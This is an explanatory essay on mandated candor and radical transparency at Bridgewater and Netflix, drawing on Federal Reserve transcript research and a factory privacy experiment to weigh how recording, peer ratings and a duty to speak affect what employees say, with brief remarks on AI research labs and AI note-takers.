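# Mandated Candor and Radical Transparency in Companies, and Whether AI Research Organizations Can Adopt Them

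## What mandated candor is and where it came from

Mandated candor is a management practice in which a company requires employees to criticize one another's work, including their bosses', and penalizes those who withhold criticism. The best-known examples are two American companies, the hedge fund manager Bridgewater Associates and the streaming company Netflix. Both published their rules, so outsiders can compare them with what happened at each company.

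The practice is a response to a problem most workplaces have. An employee sees a fault, such as a forecast built on bad data or a manager who humiliates people. If she raises it and is right, the firm gets most of the benefit, while she is left with an annoyed colleague or a boss who remembers the remark when he sets her pay. So she says nothing, and others who noticed the same fault may well stay silent for the same reason. In the 2020 version of its culture memo, Netflix observed that people who consistently say what they think of others are, in most settings, "quickly isolated and banished". Pride makes speaking up riskier. In *Bridgewater's Original Philosophy*, a statement of values first written in the 1990s, Bridgewater's founder, Ray Dalio, argued that people tie their egos to their mistakes and so take any mention of a mistake as a personal attack.

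AI research organizations have the same problem, and if someone there doesn't voice a doubt about a safety test, people outside the organization could be hurt too. Whether these organizations could adopt the remedy depends on what each of its rules does.

### Permission, duty and visibility

A candor regime is a set of company rules that require employees to voice criticism and punish or mark down those who withhold it. People often confuse this requirement with permission to speak and with visibility. Permission, as in an open-door policy, lets employees object but doesn't penalize them for staying silent. Visibility is how many people get to see or hear what someone said. A firm could require criticism but keep it between two people, or broadcast every meeting without requiring anyone to speak up.

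Bridgewater combined all of these. A rule in Dalio's rulebook, *Principles*, gives every employee a right to understand what makes sense (visibility) and adds that "no one has the right to hold a critical opinion without speaking up" (duty). Meaning Ring's *Create an environment in which everyone has the right to understand* (2019) reproduces the rule, along with the line beneath it, "Speak up, own it, or get out." Dalio forbids employees to complain privately to each other or even in their own heads. But an employee who has lost the argument must still go along with the decision. Netflix's current memo, *The Best Work of Our Lives*, has a similar rule, "disagree then commit".

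Dalio calls the visibility part radical transparency. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), he said in a talk that radical transparency means sharing the reasoning behind decisions, while radical truthfulness means saying how you really feel and challenging others. At Bridgewater, radical transparency came to mean making nearly all internal discussion, ratings and mistakes visible to all staff. Writers also apply the phrase loosely to Netflix. In *Keep exceptions to radical transparency very rare*, Dalio concedes that no firm fully reaches the ideal of total openness.

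Netflix's duty is looser on paper. *Reference Guide on our Freedom & Responsibility Culture*, the slide deck that made the company's culture famous, lists honesty as a value, which includes saying about colleagues only what you would say to their faces. An employee can follow that rule by saying nothing. Courage, another value in the deck, partly addresses this by asking employees to say what they think even when it is controversial, and to question actions that go against the company's values. Netflix likens this to an honor code, under which a person pledges not to lie, cheat or steal and also not to tolerate those who do. The last clause makes speaking up a duty, because a bystander who keeps quiet breaks the code. Netflix says it reinforces these values in hiring, pay reviews, promotions, exits and 360 reviews (in which colleagues above, below and beside a person all assess them), so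 an employee who stays silent could miss a raise or lose their job, at least in principle.

### Psychological safety and the duty to speak

Psychological safety is a belief rather than a rule. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson (1999) defined it as a shared belief among team members that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". These risks are small and ordinary, such as admitting an error or telling a colleague that he is wrong. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, which has the same title, Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from cohesiveness, since a close-knit team can suppress disagreement until it falls into groupthink. She also distinguished it from permissiveness and constant good cheer, so a psychologically safe team can be very hard on bad work.

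A simple model shows how psychological safety differs from a duty to speak. Suppose a person who raises a fault expects a benefit *b* and a harm *c* to herself. She speaks when *b* > *c*, which is probably rare for serious faults. Psychological safety lowers *c*. A candor regime leaves *c* unchanged but adds a penalty *p* for silence, so she speaks when *b* + *p* > *c*. Both changes lead more people to speak.

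They lead people to say different things, though. Under a penalty, she can escape *p* with anything that counts as criticism, and the safest choice will usually be trivial, such as a muddled chart, a peer's tone of voice, or some harmless lapse of her own. This is performed candor, meaning criticism or confession that a person offers to satisfy the rule and chooses because it is safe rather than important. The firm could try to set a bigger penalty for withholding a bigger criticism, but it would then have to find out what people withheld, which it cannot see.

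This sketch leaves a lot out. People also speak up from loyalty, or because bad work irritates them, and a duty might lower *c* if it makes criticism so common that nobody resents it. Defenders of candor regimes rely heavily on that last possibility. Still, the model gives a reason to expect that a duty works best where people already feel safe, and that imposing one on frightened people will mostly produce criticism of minor faults.

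Bridgewater itself has partly accepted this view. In a later restatement of its culture, it still holds every member of the firm responsible for being honest and direct. But it also describes two ways the system can fail: people may feel unable to speak at all, or they may hold back part of their view because they fear a backlash. It makes managers accountable for noticing when this happens. It also says that feedback matters most when people with less power give it to people with more, because that feedback meets the most obstacles.

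The phrase "radical candor" also causes confusion. It comes from Kim Scott's 2017 book of that name, which draws on her years leading teams in Silicon Valley and advises bosses to care personally about employees while challenging them directly. Scott calls challenging without showing care "obnoxious aggression", caring without challenging "ruinous empathy", and doing neither "manipulative insincerity". Radical candor is a style of managing, whereas radical transparency is a system that a company has to set up. A single manager could adopt radical candor without recording meetings or changing anyone's contract, and an employee who kept quiet would break no rule.

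### The 1993 memo and the Principles

Dalio founded Bridgewater in 1975 in his two-bedroom apartment in New York. By the time Dalio (2017) told the story of its rules in *How Ray Dalio Built the World's Biggest Hedge Fund*, the firm managed about $160 billion for more than 350 institutional clients and had about 1,500 employees, up from around 100 in the early 2000s. In 2025 it had about 1,300 employees and $92 billion under management. Dalio gave up the title of chief executive in 2011, later served as co-chief executive, and left that post in 2017. Nir Bar Dea has run the firm alone since March 2023.

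The rules go back to a complaint about Dalio. In the winter of 1993 three senior colleagues, Bob Prince, Giselle Wagner and Dan Bernstein, invited him to dinner to discuss how he affected people, and sent a memo ahead. They praised his intelligence, energy and high standards, but told him that he sometimes made employees feel "incompetent, unnecessary, humiliated, overwhelmed, belittled, oppressed, or otherwise bad", more so when he was under stress, and that this left people less motivated. They also warned that in a small company where people talked openly, everyone felt it when he treated one person badly. They were therefore identifying openness, later the firm's main remedy, as one way the harm spread.

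Dalio writes that the memo hurt and surprised him, and that he wondered why people had not told him directly. He saw a choice between being "radically truthful" and having happy employees, and decided to look for a way to have as much of both as possible. When he asked the three about it, he learned that people who knew him well minded his manner less because they understood that he meant well, while people with less contact took offense. In Scott's terms, he was challenging everyone, but only those close to him could see that he cared. He reasoned that people had to be clear about their principles for dealing with each other if they were to be this frank, so he began to write those principles down.

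This account comes from Dalio's own book, which recommends the resulting system and quotes only the gist of the memo. It is still a bit odd that three people told the founder he humiliated his staff, and what followed over the years was a written code that bound the staff as well. In his philosophy statement, Dalio wrote that conflict in pursuit of excellence was strongly encouraged and "in fact demanded", that superiors had to encourage subordinates to debate them, and that the thin-skinned should work somewhere else. An employee who felt belittled could now point to a rule that entitled her to tell him so to his face, though in the same statement she could read that she might not belong at the company.

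In 2006, as the firm grew and many new managers asked him for advice, Dalio circulated a rough list of about 60 work principles for comment. The list eventually grew to a few hundred. He put the *Principles* online in 2011, and people had downloaded them more than 3.5 million times by around the time of his 2017 book, according to CIO's interview *Ray Dalio*.

### The Netflix deck

Netflix mailed its first DVD in 1998 and later moved to streaming. By 2024 it had more than 13,000 employees and about 260 million subscribing households. Reed Hastings, a co-founder, was chief executive when the company's culture took shape and stepped down in 2023. He wrote the Netflix culture deck with Patty McCord, chief talent officer from 1998 to 2012, and some colleagues, and published it in August 2009. Netflix's *Sharing Our Latest Culture Memo* gives its length as 125 pages, but Michael Copeland counted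 128 slides in *The Netflix Playbook* (*Fortune*, 2009). Copeland read the deck only after a fourth startup chief executive brought it up. *How Netflix Reinvented HR* (McCord, 2014) reports that it had been viewed more than five million times.

The deck's main argument is about growth, not candor. As a company grows, it becomes more complex, managers add procedures to prevent chaos, the procedures drive out the most inventive people, and the company can no longer adapt when its market shifts. Hastings and his colleagues proposed keeping rules few and raising the share of excellent employees faster than complexity grows. In their approach, candor partly replaces rules. Netflix wrote in another version of the memo that feedback helps the company avoid lasting misunderstandings and the need for rules.

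Hastings and his colleagues also limited their argument for having few rules. They wrote that Netflix works in a creative market, "not a safety‐critical market like medicine or nuclear power", so it can fix most errors quickly instead of preventing them. An AI laboratory does creative work too, but some of its errors could be safety-critical. The argument doesn't apply to those errors, and the laboratory would need formal checks as well as candor.

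### The case its defenders make

Defenders of mandated candor argue that criticism does more harm hidden than open. Dalio, in *Be extremely open*, argues that bad behavior thrives when people can act in secret and nobody can call it out. In an open culture, anyone can raise a suspected problem and others can examine whether it is one. The same reasoning lies behind the rules against talking behind people's backs. Farnam Street, a blog, quotes a passage from *Principles* in which Dalio says that Bridgewater rewards people for challenging their superiors, which other firms discourage, and punishes them for criticizing a subordinate behind his back, which other firms encourage. On this view, an ordinary polite office is crueler than an open one because a person's reputation can suffer without his ever hearing why. Dalio even says that "accuracy and kindness are the same thing", since a kind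 but false assessment harms the person who receives it.

They also hold that people can learn to tolerate it. Dalio told Goldman Sachs that an idea meritocracy, his term for a firm in which the best idea wins whoever had it, requires people to say what they honestly think and to master thoughtful disagreement, which he considers a skill. Netflix acknowledges that its level of candor is hard for new hires and for people from places where direct feedback is uncommon, and says it coaches them. *Bridgewater Associates*, an admiring profile in Leaders, reported that many new hires at Bridgewater needed around 18 months to adjust, after which most could not imagine working anywhere else.

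The 18-month figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it describes only the people who stayed, and those who found the place unbearable had presumably left by then. Dalio advises anyone who can't get the openness they want, or who wants less of it, to leave. If people follow this advice, a company that mandates candor will end up with contented staff whether it teaches people to bear criticism or only filters out those who can't.

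Dalio describes warmly praising a new researcher and, a few days later, warning him about chatting at length during work. The researcher concluded that he was about to lose his job. Dalio blames himself for not putting the remark in perspective, and he advises people who receive criticism to ask whether it is accurate before they worry about what it implies. That advice is reasonable in a seminar but harder to follow in a firm that also uses its assessments to decide who stays, so the researcher's mistake was understandable.

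A company can't easily tell when an employee keeps an opinion to herself, so a duty to criticize is nearly unenforceable on its own. A working candor regime needs other practices to support it. Bridgewater recorded its meetings so that others could check afterwards who had said what to whom. Its employees also rated one another, through an app called the Dot Collector and profiles known as baseball cards, so holding back could lower a person's standing. Netflix made feedback a routine part of the job, which gave employees occasions to criticize. Both companies backed the duty with the threat of dismissal, through Bridgewater's "get out" and Netflix's keeper test, in which managers ask themselves whether they would fight to keep each employee. A company could adopt any one of these practices without the rest.

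## Recording meetings and opening the tapes to everyone

Bridgewater's recordings helped enforce its rule against talking behind people's backs. An employee could hear what colleagues had said about him, and a manager who gave people different accounts of a decision risked someone comparing those accounts.

### From the recorder to the training clip

Accounts differ on how much Bridgewater taped. In Talks at Google (2018), Dalio said the firm kept video or audio of all meetings, "so that nothing is hidden". Two years earlier, in a reply to a New York Times article that Fortune (2016) printed in full, he had made the slightly weaker claim that employees could hear virtually all discussions. Business Insider's *Like 'reality television'*, which draws on interviews with former employees, reported that the majority of meetings were recorded and described the audio recorder or camera as opt-in.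 A meeting is therefore taped only if someone in the room decides to switch the recorder on, though suggesting that it stay off is probably awkward in a firm that treats secrecy as a vice.

Dalio's published exceptions to open access also cover private personal matters, information that could hurt the firm if it spread (such as its investment logic or a legal dispute), and subjects like pay, where he judged the distraction would outweigh the benefit.

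Bridgewater's rule is that people who mention an absent colleague in a meeting send him the recording. The firm also sends some tapes of important meetings to everyone. Staff can look up older recordings in the Transparency Library, the firm's internal archive. According to Investment Officer, a publication for professional investors, they could go back at any time to check who said what.

Bridgewater also turns some tapes that contain a "teachable moment" into compulsory lessons, which it calls management principles training. Employees spend at least an hour a week analyzing recordings of their colleagues' meetings and answering questions about what they observed. Dalio introduced the lessons when the firm was growing fast, to pass on his ideas about management to people he no longer worked with directly. Business Insider put the firm's headcount at 1,700, so the lessons took up at least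 1,700 hours a week, roughly the working time of 42 full-time employees. Job applicants see a couple of examples before they join, so they have some idea of what they are agreeing to.

The lessons make an ordinary meeting riskier for the people who speak in it. A person who loses an argument in front of five colleagues can normally expect them to forget it. At Bridgewater, she could not know while speaking whether her audience would be the people in the room, an absent colleague, the entire staff or next year's applicants.

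In a reply that Fortune printed, Dalio defended the practice by arguing that people in an idea meritocracy need to hear things for themselves and not "through the spin of others", and that bad things happen behind closed doors. He also cited an anonymous survey in which employees rated their agreement that Bridgewater's culture and principles were key to its success at 4.4 out of 5. That score is high, but it doesn't measure whether people speak candidly when recorded. An employee could sincerely believe that the culture made the firm rich and still choose her words carefully whenever the recorder was on.

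### A questioning that became a lesson

The Economist's *Ray Dalio is a monster, suggests a new book. Is it fair?* (2023) retells the best-known story about the tapes, which opens *The Fund*, a 2023 book about Dalio by New York Times reporter Rob Copeland. Dalio was questioning an employee whom he apparently knew to be pregnant, and he repeatedly called her an "idiot" until she ran from the room sobbing. He was supposedly delighted, and regarded this "probing" as proof that he would seek the truth whatever the consequences. The recording of the exchange went into the firm's library of meetings, and Dalio had someone edit it into a clip to show to future employees.

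Bridgewater replied on the day of publication with an email to staff, *CEO Nir Bar Dea's Statement to the Bridgewater Community* (Bar Dea, 2023). Bar Dea called the book "ridiculously inaccurate" and wrote that much of it was false. He declined to answer it point by point because he thought this would distract the staff and help the author sell copies. He invited staff to bring questions to him or the other leaders, and reminded them that the firm promised they could make sense of things for themselves. He did not specifically deny the taped questioning in the email.

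This leaves an outsider with a detailed accusation and a general denial. If the story is true, a recording of the event exists or once existed, and anyone who heard it could settle most of the dispute. But Bridgewater opened its tapes only to employees.

If the book's account is accurate, the founder who insulted a crying subordinate on tape also decided which part of the tape people would watch and what they should learn from it. That undermines what should have been an ideal test of Dalio's claim that openness stops bad behavior, because access to a recording helps a junior employee much less if her boss controls the editing. The Economist also summarizes Copeland's broader claim that the system, which let staff file complaints as well as listen to tapes, produced petty gripes at best (one concerned "wrinkled" peas in the cafeteria) and a culture of fear at worst.

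### Discipline and conformity

One ugly meeting can't show how recording affects thousands of routine ones. In theory, recording should affect people in two ways, which *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) calls discipline and conformity. Discipline is the extra effort people make because others will judge them. For example, an analyst reads a report before the meeting because the tape would show if she hadn't. Conformity is the tendency to avoid standing out. If the same analyst has a doubt about the report but isn't sure of it, she may keep quiet rather than risk being the only person on the tape who was wrong.

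The case for discipline goes back to a model by the economist Bengt Holmström. A worker's future rewards depend on how able other people think she is. They judge this from her performance, which is partly luck. What she gains from a little more effort today is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{\infty} \beta^{s}\,\frac{h}{k+sh}$$

where *s* counts future periods, *β* is how much she values the next period relative to the current one, *h* is how precisely observers can read each performance, and *k* is how much they already know about her ability. Recording a meeting raises *h*. That makes every term larger, so she prepares more. A large *k* makes every term smaller, because someone with a thirty-year reputation has little to gain from one more good meeting. Newcomers should therefore react most to a tape.

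Conformity also depends on whether people know their own ability. In a model by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, people who are unsure of their ability copy one another. Other economists have shown that people who know how good they are may take contrary positions to look clever. Recording meetings strengthens whichever tendency people already have.

The people listening to Bridgewater's tapes had learned to admire criticism, so employees could conform by making a show of candor. An employee who wanted to fit in might vigorously criticize a colleague's slides but leave the founder's forecast unchallenged. A firm could therefore count many criticisms on its recordings and still have a conformity problem.

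### The Federal Reserve's hidden transcripts

The most careful tests of these ideas come from outside candor regimes, at the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. Nineteen people take part in the discussion at its eight meetings a year: the seven governors, who work in Washington, and the 12 presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks. Only 12 of them vote at any one meeting.

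Staff had taped these meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members knew about the tapes but believed the staff erased them. The staff did record over the tapes, but only after typing out the discussion almost word for word, and they kept the transcripts. Most members learned about the transcripts on a conference call on October 15, 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new meetings. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that members would stop airing half-formed ideas and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

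Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said when they thought they were speaking in private with what they said once they knew the public would read it. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to do this, using meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan would propose an interest rate and then ask the others for their views, so each member had a definite proposal to accept or oppose. Meade and Stasavage found that members were less likely to oppose him aloud after 1993, even accounting for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts.

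*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives simple counts from the same data. The counts cover only voting members and leave out 1993, because it is hard to tell who knew what that year.

| Voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Opinions voiced | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken disagreements with Greenspan | 48 | 27 |
| – by governors | 17 | 5 |
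| – by bank presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Votes against his proposal | 35 | 13 |
| – by governors | 16 | 2 |
| – by bank presidents | 19 | 11 |

Spoken disagreement therefore fell from about 15% of opinions to about 8%. These rates are low enough that coding errors could matter. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005), which introduced the data, originally reported that voting members had disagreed aloud 28% of the time, but Meade later corrected this to 11.8%. The counts in the table fit the corrected figure, so the mistake was probably in her published table and not in the data that the others used.

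The votes are harder to explain. Meade and Stasavage used them as a check on their result. The Fed had always published votes, so releasing transcripts should not have changed them, and in their statistical model it didn't. In the raw counts, though, votes against Greenspan fell by 63%, compared with a 44% fall in spoken disagreement. Either the economic controls account for most of that drop, or 48 dissenting votes over eight years are too few to detect an effect. Something else, such as a change in membership or in Greenspan's standing, may also have made people more agreeable in both speech and votes. Swank and colleagues ruled out one rival explanation, that the later years were easier, because the committee changed its interest rate ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one.

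### What the transcripts show about newcomers

To try to account for other changes over the period, Hansen, McMahon and Prat also tested whether the committee's less experienced members changed more after 1993 than its veterans did. Anything that affected everyone in a meeting equally, such as a recession or a new fashion in economics, drops out of this comparison. Their main sample was the 19 people serving when the news broke, over the four years before and the four years after.

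They measured speech by computer, partly by counting words, questions and numbers. They also used a topic model, an algorithm that groups words into themes by how often they occur together and estimates how much of a speech belongs to each theme. They separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members describe the state of the economy from notes prepared over several weeks. In the second, members react to Greenspan's proposal. Discipline should show up mostly in the prepared part and conformity mostly in the reaction.

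In the prepared part, all members used about 53% more numbers after 1993. The increase for a newcomer exceeded that for a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system by 48% of the earlier average. Newcomers also spent relatively more time on data and covered a wider range of subjects. This pattern suggests that members were preparing more carefully.

The policy discussion changed in a different way, as Hansen and colleagues report:

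| Policy discussion | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +30% | no clear difference |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers used | +45% | +78% |

Members spoke less often but at greater length, and they asked one another fewer questions. Newcomers in particular made a few long statements full of figures and then kept quiet. They also covered a narrower range of topics than before, and their topics came closer to the committee's average. Some of the overall decline in statements and questions could come from editing, because after 1993 the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly and may have cut small interjections. Editing is less likely to explain the gap between newcomers and veterans, unless the editors cut newcomers' remarks more heavily. Hansen and colleagues also repeated the analysis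 as if the change had happened in October 1990, and found hardly any statistically significant differences between newcomers and veterans. But in that test, newcomers' extra use of numbers in the prepared part was about as large as after the real change, though the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant, so the finding about numbers is weaker than it looks.

The two studies' findings on disagreement differ more than their summaries suggest. Hansen and colleagues used the topics each member raised to estimate how likely that member was to be disagreeing with Greenspan. By this measure, average disagreement on the committee did not detectably change after 1993, whereas Meade and Stasavage found that it fell. Newcomers did become less likely to disagree relative to veterans, but the effect was only about 3.5%. When Hansen and colleagues repeated their newcomer comparison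 using the earlier study's hand-coded disagreements, the result pointed in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The loss of back-and-forth is therefore much better established than the loss of dissent.

They also disagree about whether publication did harm. Meade and Stasavage warned that openness had hindered free deliberation and may have let Greenspan's views dominate. Hansen and colleagues thought that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. Their evidence is a measure of influence that works roughly like Google's original ranking of web pages: a member scores highly if others, especially influential others, go on to talk about the subjects she raised. Newcomers' scores rose after 1993, above all for influence on Greenspan. This is suggestive, but a newcomer who had become good at guessing what Greenspan was about to discuss would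 score well too. (Newcomers did range more widely in the prepared part, which counts somewhat against that reading.)

More recently, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello tried to measure the quality of the decisions directly in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (2026), using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They also found less disagreement after 1993, by about ten percentage points among governors and four among bank presidents. They then built a model in which each member wants the right policy, leans toward higher or lower rates, and wants to look expert. They used it to estimate how often members would have made the correct recommendation with and without publication, and found that publication made recommendations worse in booms but better in recessions and overall.

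A committee could disagree less and decide better, partly because much of the dissent was predictable. The economist Calomiris (2020) notes that 78% of the dissenting votes cast by bank presidents between 1957 and 2013 were for tighter policy, compared with 28% of those cast by governors. If a member always leans the same way, we learn little about this month's economy from his dissent. Iaryczower and colleagues found that members on the record suppressed such leanings to look competent and unbiased, and that this mostly outweighed the distortions. Their conclusion depends on a model that divides members into experts who always know the right answer and partly informed members who want to pass for experts, and that reduces each decision to a choice between tighter and looser policy. Still, it is a real reason not to treat every lost disagreement as lost information.

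None of this applies directly to a company like Bridgewater. Fed transcripts come out five years later, and most of their readers are strangers. Governors serve terms of up to 14 years and bank presidents five, so a foolish remark will not quickly cost them their jobs. Bridgewater's tapes reached colleagues and bosses almost at once, and those same people decided on ratings and dismissals, so both effects are probably stronger there. Stronger conformity is a concern because the Fed's junior members asked far fewer questions even with long terms and a five-year delay.

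### Where candid talk goes

People who stop saying something on tape may keep saying it elsewhere. Swank and colleagues modeled this with a committee of three people who must decide whether to change a policy. Each member is either able, and always reads the situation correctly, or not able, and does no better than a coin toss. Members don't know which type they are, and the public never finds out whether the decision was right. Able members always agree with each other, so disagreement is a sign that somebody isn't able.

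Suppose the public initially gives each of three members a 50% chance of being able. If all three agree, it should raise that chance to about 64%. If they split two to one, the two in the majority stay at 50% and the dissenter drops to about 17%. The dissenter may well be right, but the public can't tell. All three would therefore like to hide a split, and if an official record would expose it, they can meet beforehand, disagree in private and then present a united front. Swank and colleagues call this a pre-meeting. When everyone attends it, the official meeting is staged and the public learns nothing. When only some attend, the decision can be worse than it would have been behind closed doors, because those left out contribute less.

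The Fed's experience fits fairly well with the idea that publishing records of meetings moves disagreement into private conversations. Greenspan had predicted that publication would lead to one-on-one talks before meetings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later wrote that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Greenspan later replaced the visits with a board meeting the day before, which Meyer found a much truer exchange of ideas than the official meeting. Bank presidents did not take part, so only the governors had this private place to disagree. Governors' spoken disagreements in the official meeting fell by 71%, from 17 to 5, while those of the presidents fell by 29%. The pattern lasted. According to Calomiris, bank presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013, and members negotiated potentially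 embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting.

Meyer joined the board after the change, so his memories can't show that publication caused the private talks. Greenspan may already have been holding them for years. Hansen and colleagues also doubt that pre-meetings explain their results, which were stronger for the presidents alone, who worked outside the building. Probably some of the candor moved into private talks, and some was lost among people who had no such talks.

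Bridgewater's rules seem intended to prevent these private pre-meetings. Employees must send a tape to anyone mentioned on it and may not complain in private, so criticizing an absent colleague at a pre-meeting would break the rules. A firm that recorded meetings without adopting these rules should expect more conversations in corridors. Even with the rules, it would depend on people to obey them when nobody was recording, and two employees who trust each other could still talk privately. New hires and unpopular people are the least likely to be included in those conversations.

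### Curtains on a factory floor

An experiment in southern China tested whether the opposite policy, giving people more privacy, would make them work better. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a plant with 14,000 employees that could make up to two million mobile devices a week. Its managers believed strongly in visibility. They could see across factory floors as long as football fields. Hat colors showed everyone's role and rank, and whiteboards at the lines displayed hourly output.

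Bernstein first placed three Chinese-born undergraduates on the lines as ordinary workers, and only three managers at the plant knew who they were. The students lived in the dormitories and recorded their observations during breaks, collecting about 800 hours of material in 11 working days. Almost immediately, experienced workers taught them faster ways of doing the job and told them to stop using them whenever a manager or customer came into view. One task was to attach bar-code stickers to metal covers, fit the covers on circuit boards and scan the codes. The official method was to label and mount the covers one at a time, then take every board out again to scan it. Workers preferred to scan the stickers while they were still lined up on the roll, and one student judged their way of applying the stickers at least four times faster. When visitors approached, the workers went back to the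 slow method, and output near the visitors fell.

The workers were paid a flat rate per shift, so they gained no money from the faster methods. Those who answered the students' questions said that explaining an improvement to management took more effort than it was worth, and they did not describe themselves as rebels. A training coordinator who had spent nine years at the factory said managers would ask for data on how much an idea was worth, and workers had none. The suggestion boxes on the lines stayed empty. The open building even helped people hide things, because they could see a manager coming from a long way off.

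Bernstein then ran a five-month field experiment in which curtains hid some production lines from the rest of the floor. Output on those lines rose significantly and stayed higher. The workers inside could still see each other, so the curtains gave privacy to the group, not to individuals. He argued that this let people experiment, solve problems on the spot and avoid distraction. Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014) similarly argues that people who feel exposed conceal whatever departs from the norm and sometimes stop experimenting altogether.

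Meetings resemble production lines in that people try out things that may not work, and an observer who arrives halfway through may take an experiment for a mistake. Greenspan's worry about half-formed ideas is close to the workers' worry about their shortcuts. Bernstein also cites older laboratory work in which people fell back on well-practiced responses in front of an audience, and groups brainstormed less effectively when observed. Those findings should apply to research discussions at least as well as to factory work.

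Phone factories and analysts' meetings differ greatly, though. A factory worker who hides a shortcut from her manager still uses it to make phones faster, but an analyst who hides a doubt from a meeting keeps it out of the decision. Privacy helps her only if she then voices the doubt within a smaller private group. Anyone could also count the factory's working phones, whereas a bad argument may take years to fail, and a private group might become comfortable with its own mistakes.

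The factory workers also hid practices that were less benign than clever shortcuts. Lines used more workers than the rules allowed and moved the extra ones out of sight when important visitors came. One man who kept the hourly tally wrote down 240 units whether or not he had checked the count, and a worker explained that managers would come over to complain if the number missed the target. A curtain also protects practices like these, so the experiment supports letting a team work out its ideas without an audience, but gives much less support to leaving its results unchecked.

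### AI note-takers

Bridgewater had to provide recorders, run an archive and persuade its staff that recording meetings was worth the trouble. Software that joins a call, transcribes it and writes a summary now removes most of that effort, so a firm can build up a library of its meetings without ever deciding to have one. Investment Officer reports that AI note-takers are spreading a version of Dalio's experiment across the investment industry, but this is a journalist's comparison, and the article doesn't measure what people have stopped saying. The studies of the Fed and the factory looked at older forms of exposure, so they can only suggest what effects AI note-takers might have.

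Search is probably the change that matters most. An hour of archived audio gives its speakers some protection because someone has to listen to it. With searchable text, a manager can find within seconds every remark an employee has made about a project. In Holmström's model, this again increases *h*, the precision with which others can judge a person, and should lead to more preparation as well as more caution. Search also exposes people whose recordings nobody would have been interested enough to play.

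Hansen and colleagues have in effect shown what an employer could do with such an archive. They used an algorithm to estimate, from millions of words of Fed discussion, how likely each member was to be disagreeing with the chairman at each meeting. They needed a committee that publishes its transcripts, and considerable statistical skill. A company with AI note-takers already has the transcripts, and could use a language model to make the same estimates about its own staff. Employees who realize this have a good reason to save their doubts for a conversation that isn't being recorded. If they do, the company will have a much fuller record of its meetings than Bridgewater ever had, but the record will contain fewer of its employees' doubts.

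## Rating colleagues and weighting their votes

Bridgewater tried to determine whose views to trust by having employees rate one another numerically. Each rating, called a dot, was entered in the Dot Collector and fed into the rated person's baseball card, which all colleagues could see. The firm then gave more say in decisions to people whom the system scored as more reliable on the subject, a practice it calls believability weighting.

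Bob Prince, the firm's co-chief investment officer, contrasted this with democracy and dictatorship in Business Insider's *Employees at the world's largest hedge fund rate each other*, and called it "probably the optimal way" to decide. The idea is attractive because giving a new graduate and a veteran bond trader equal votes wastes some of what the trader knows, and letting a boss decide alone wastes whatever the graduate noticed. But a company that weights votes has to find out who is reliable, and Bridgewater relied heavily on colleagues' opinions of each other.

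### The path of a dot

In a 2017 talk, *How to Build a Company Where the Best Ideas Win*, Dalio showed the audience a low rating he had received. A week after the 2016 US election, his research team met to discuss what a Trump presidency would mean for the economy. As the meeting began, Jen, a 24-year-old researcher just out of college, gave him 3 out of 10 for how well he balanced open-mindedness with assertiveness.

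To give a dot, an employee picks a colleague and a trait, enters a number from 1 to 10 and adds a short comment. Seven counts as average, so Jen's 3 was harsh. According to Business Insider, each dot is public, permanent and shows the rater's name. Others in the room also rated Dalio, some high and some low, and the app displayed all the ratings together. Dalio thinks this display is the most useful part, because people who see their own opinion as one of many start to ask how they know it is right.

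The dot then counted toward Dalio's baseball card, along with performance reviews, surveys and tests. (Bridgewater later got rid of the cards.) Accounts of the number of traits range from a few dozen to more than 100, probably in part because the list varied by job. Some had odd names, such as "Willing to Touch the Nerve". FA Magazine's *In Dalio's Quest To Outlive Himself, Principles To Become Law* (2017) reported that there were about 75 traits and that employees had to give about 15 ratings a week. By then, the firm had collected roughly 3 million dots, or 2,000 per employee.

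Someone who receives 15 dots a week gets about 750 a year, or only about ten for each of 75 traits. With ten ratings, a single 3 among nine 7s lowers the average from 7 to 6.6.

Bridgewater, however, uses a weighted average that counts a dot more heavily when the rater is more believable, so in this example a 3 from someone whose ratings count triple would lower the score to 6.0. Bridgewater never published its formula, so outsiders can't work out how far Jen's 3 moved Dalio's score, or how much further a 3 from Prince would have moved it.

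Giving a dot could also affect the rater's own standing. Jen's colleagues could see her 3 and rate her in turn for courage or poor judgment. Copeland, who wrote *The Fund*, said on the Rational Reminder podcast (*Episode 292*) that people could even get low marks for not criticizing others enough. FA Magazine reported that the firm adjusted employees' ratings based on how their answers to its weekly lessons compared with their colleagues' answers. If agreement raised a person's rating, Bridgewater was rewarding conformity while teaching independent thinking.

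Dots also helped Bridgewater enforce the duty to speak. Mark Bertolini, who became co-chief executive in 2022, sat silently through a discussion of conflicts of interest at his first board meeting. He says in The Profile's *Bridgewater Co-CEO Mark Bertolini on the Value of 'Radical Transparency'* that a colleague sent him a 4, with a message that Bertolini knew more about the subject than everyone else put together and should open his mouth. The colleague noticed his silence and penalized it on the spot, which a written rule can't do. But this worked because the colleague already knew that Bertolini, a former head of the insurer Aetna, had something to say. A junior analyst who has found an error that nobody else suspects can stay silent without getting a 4.

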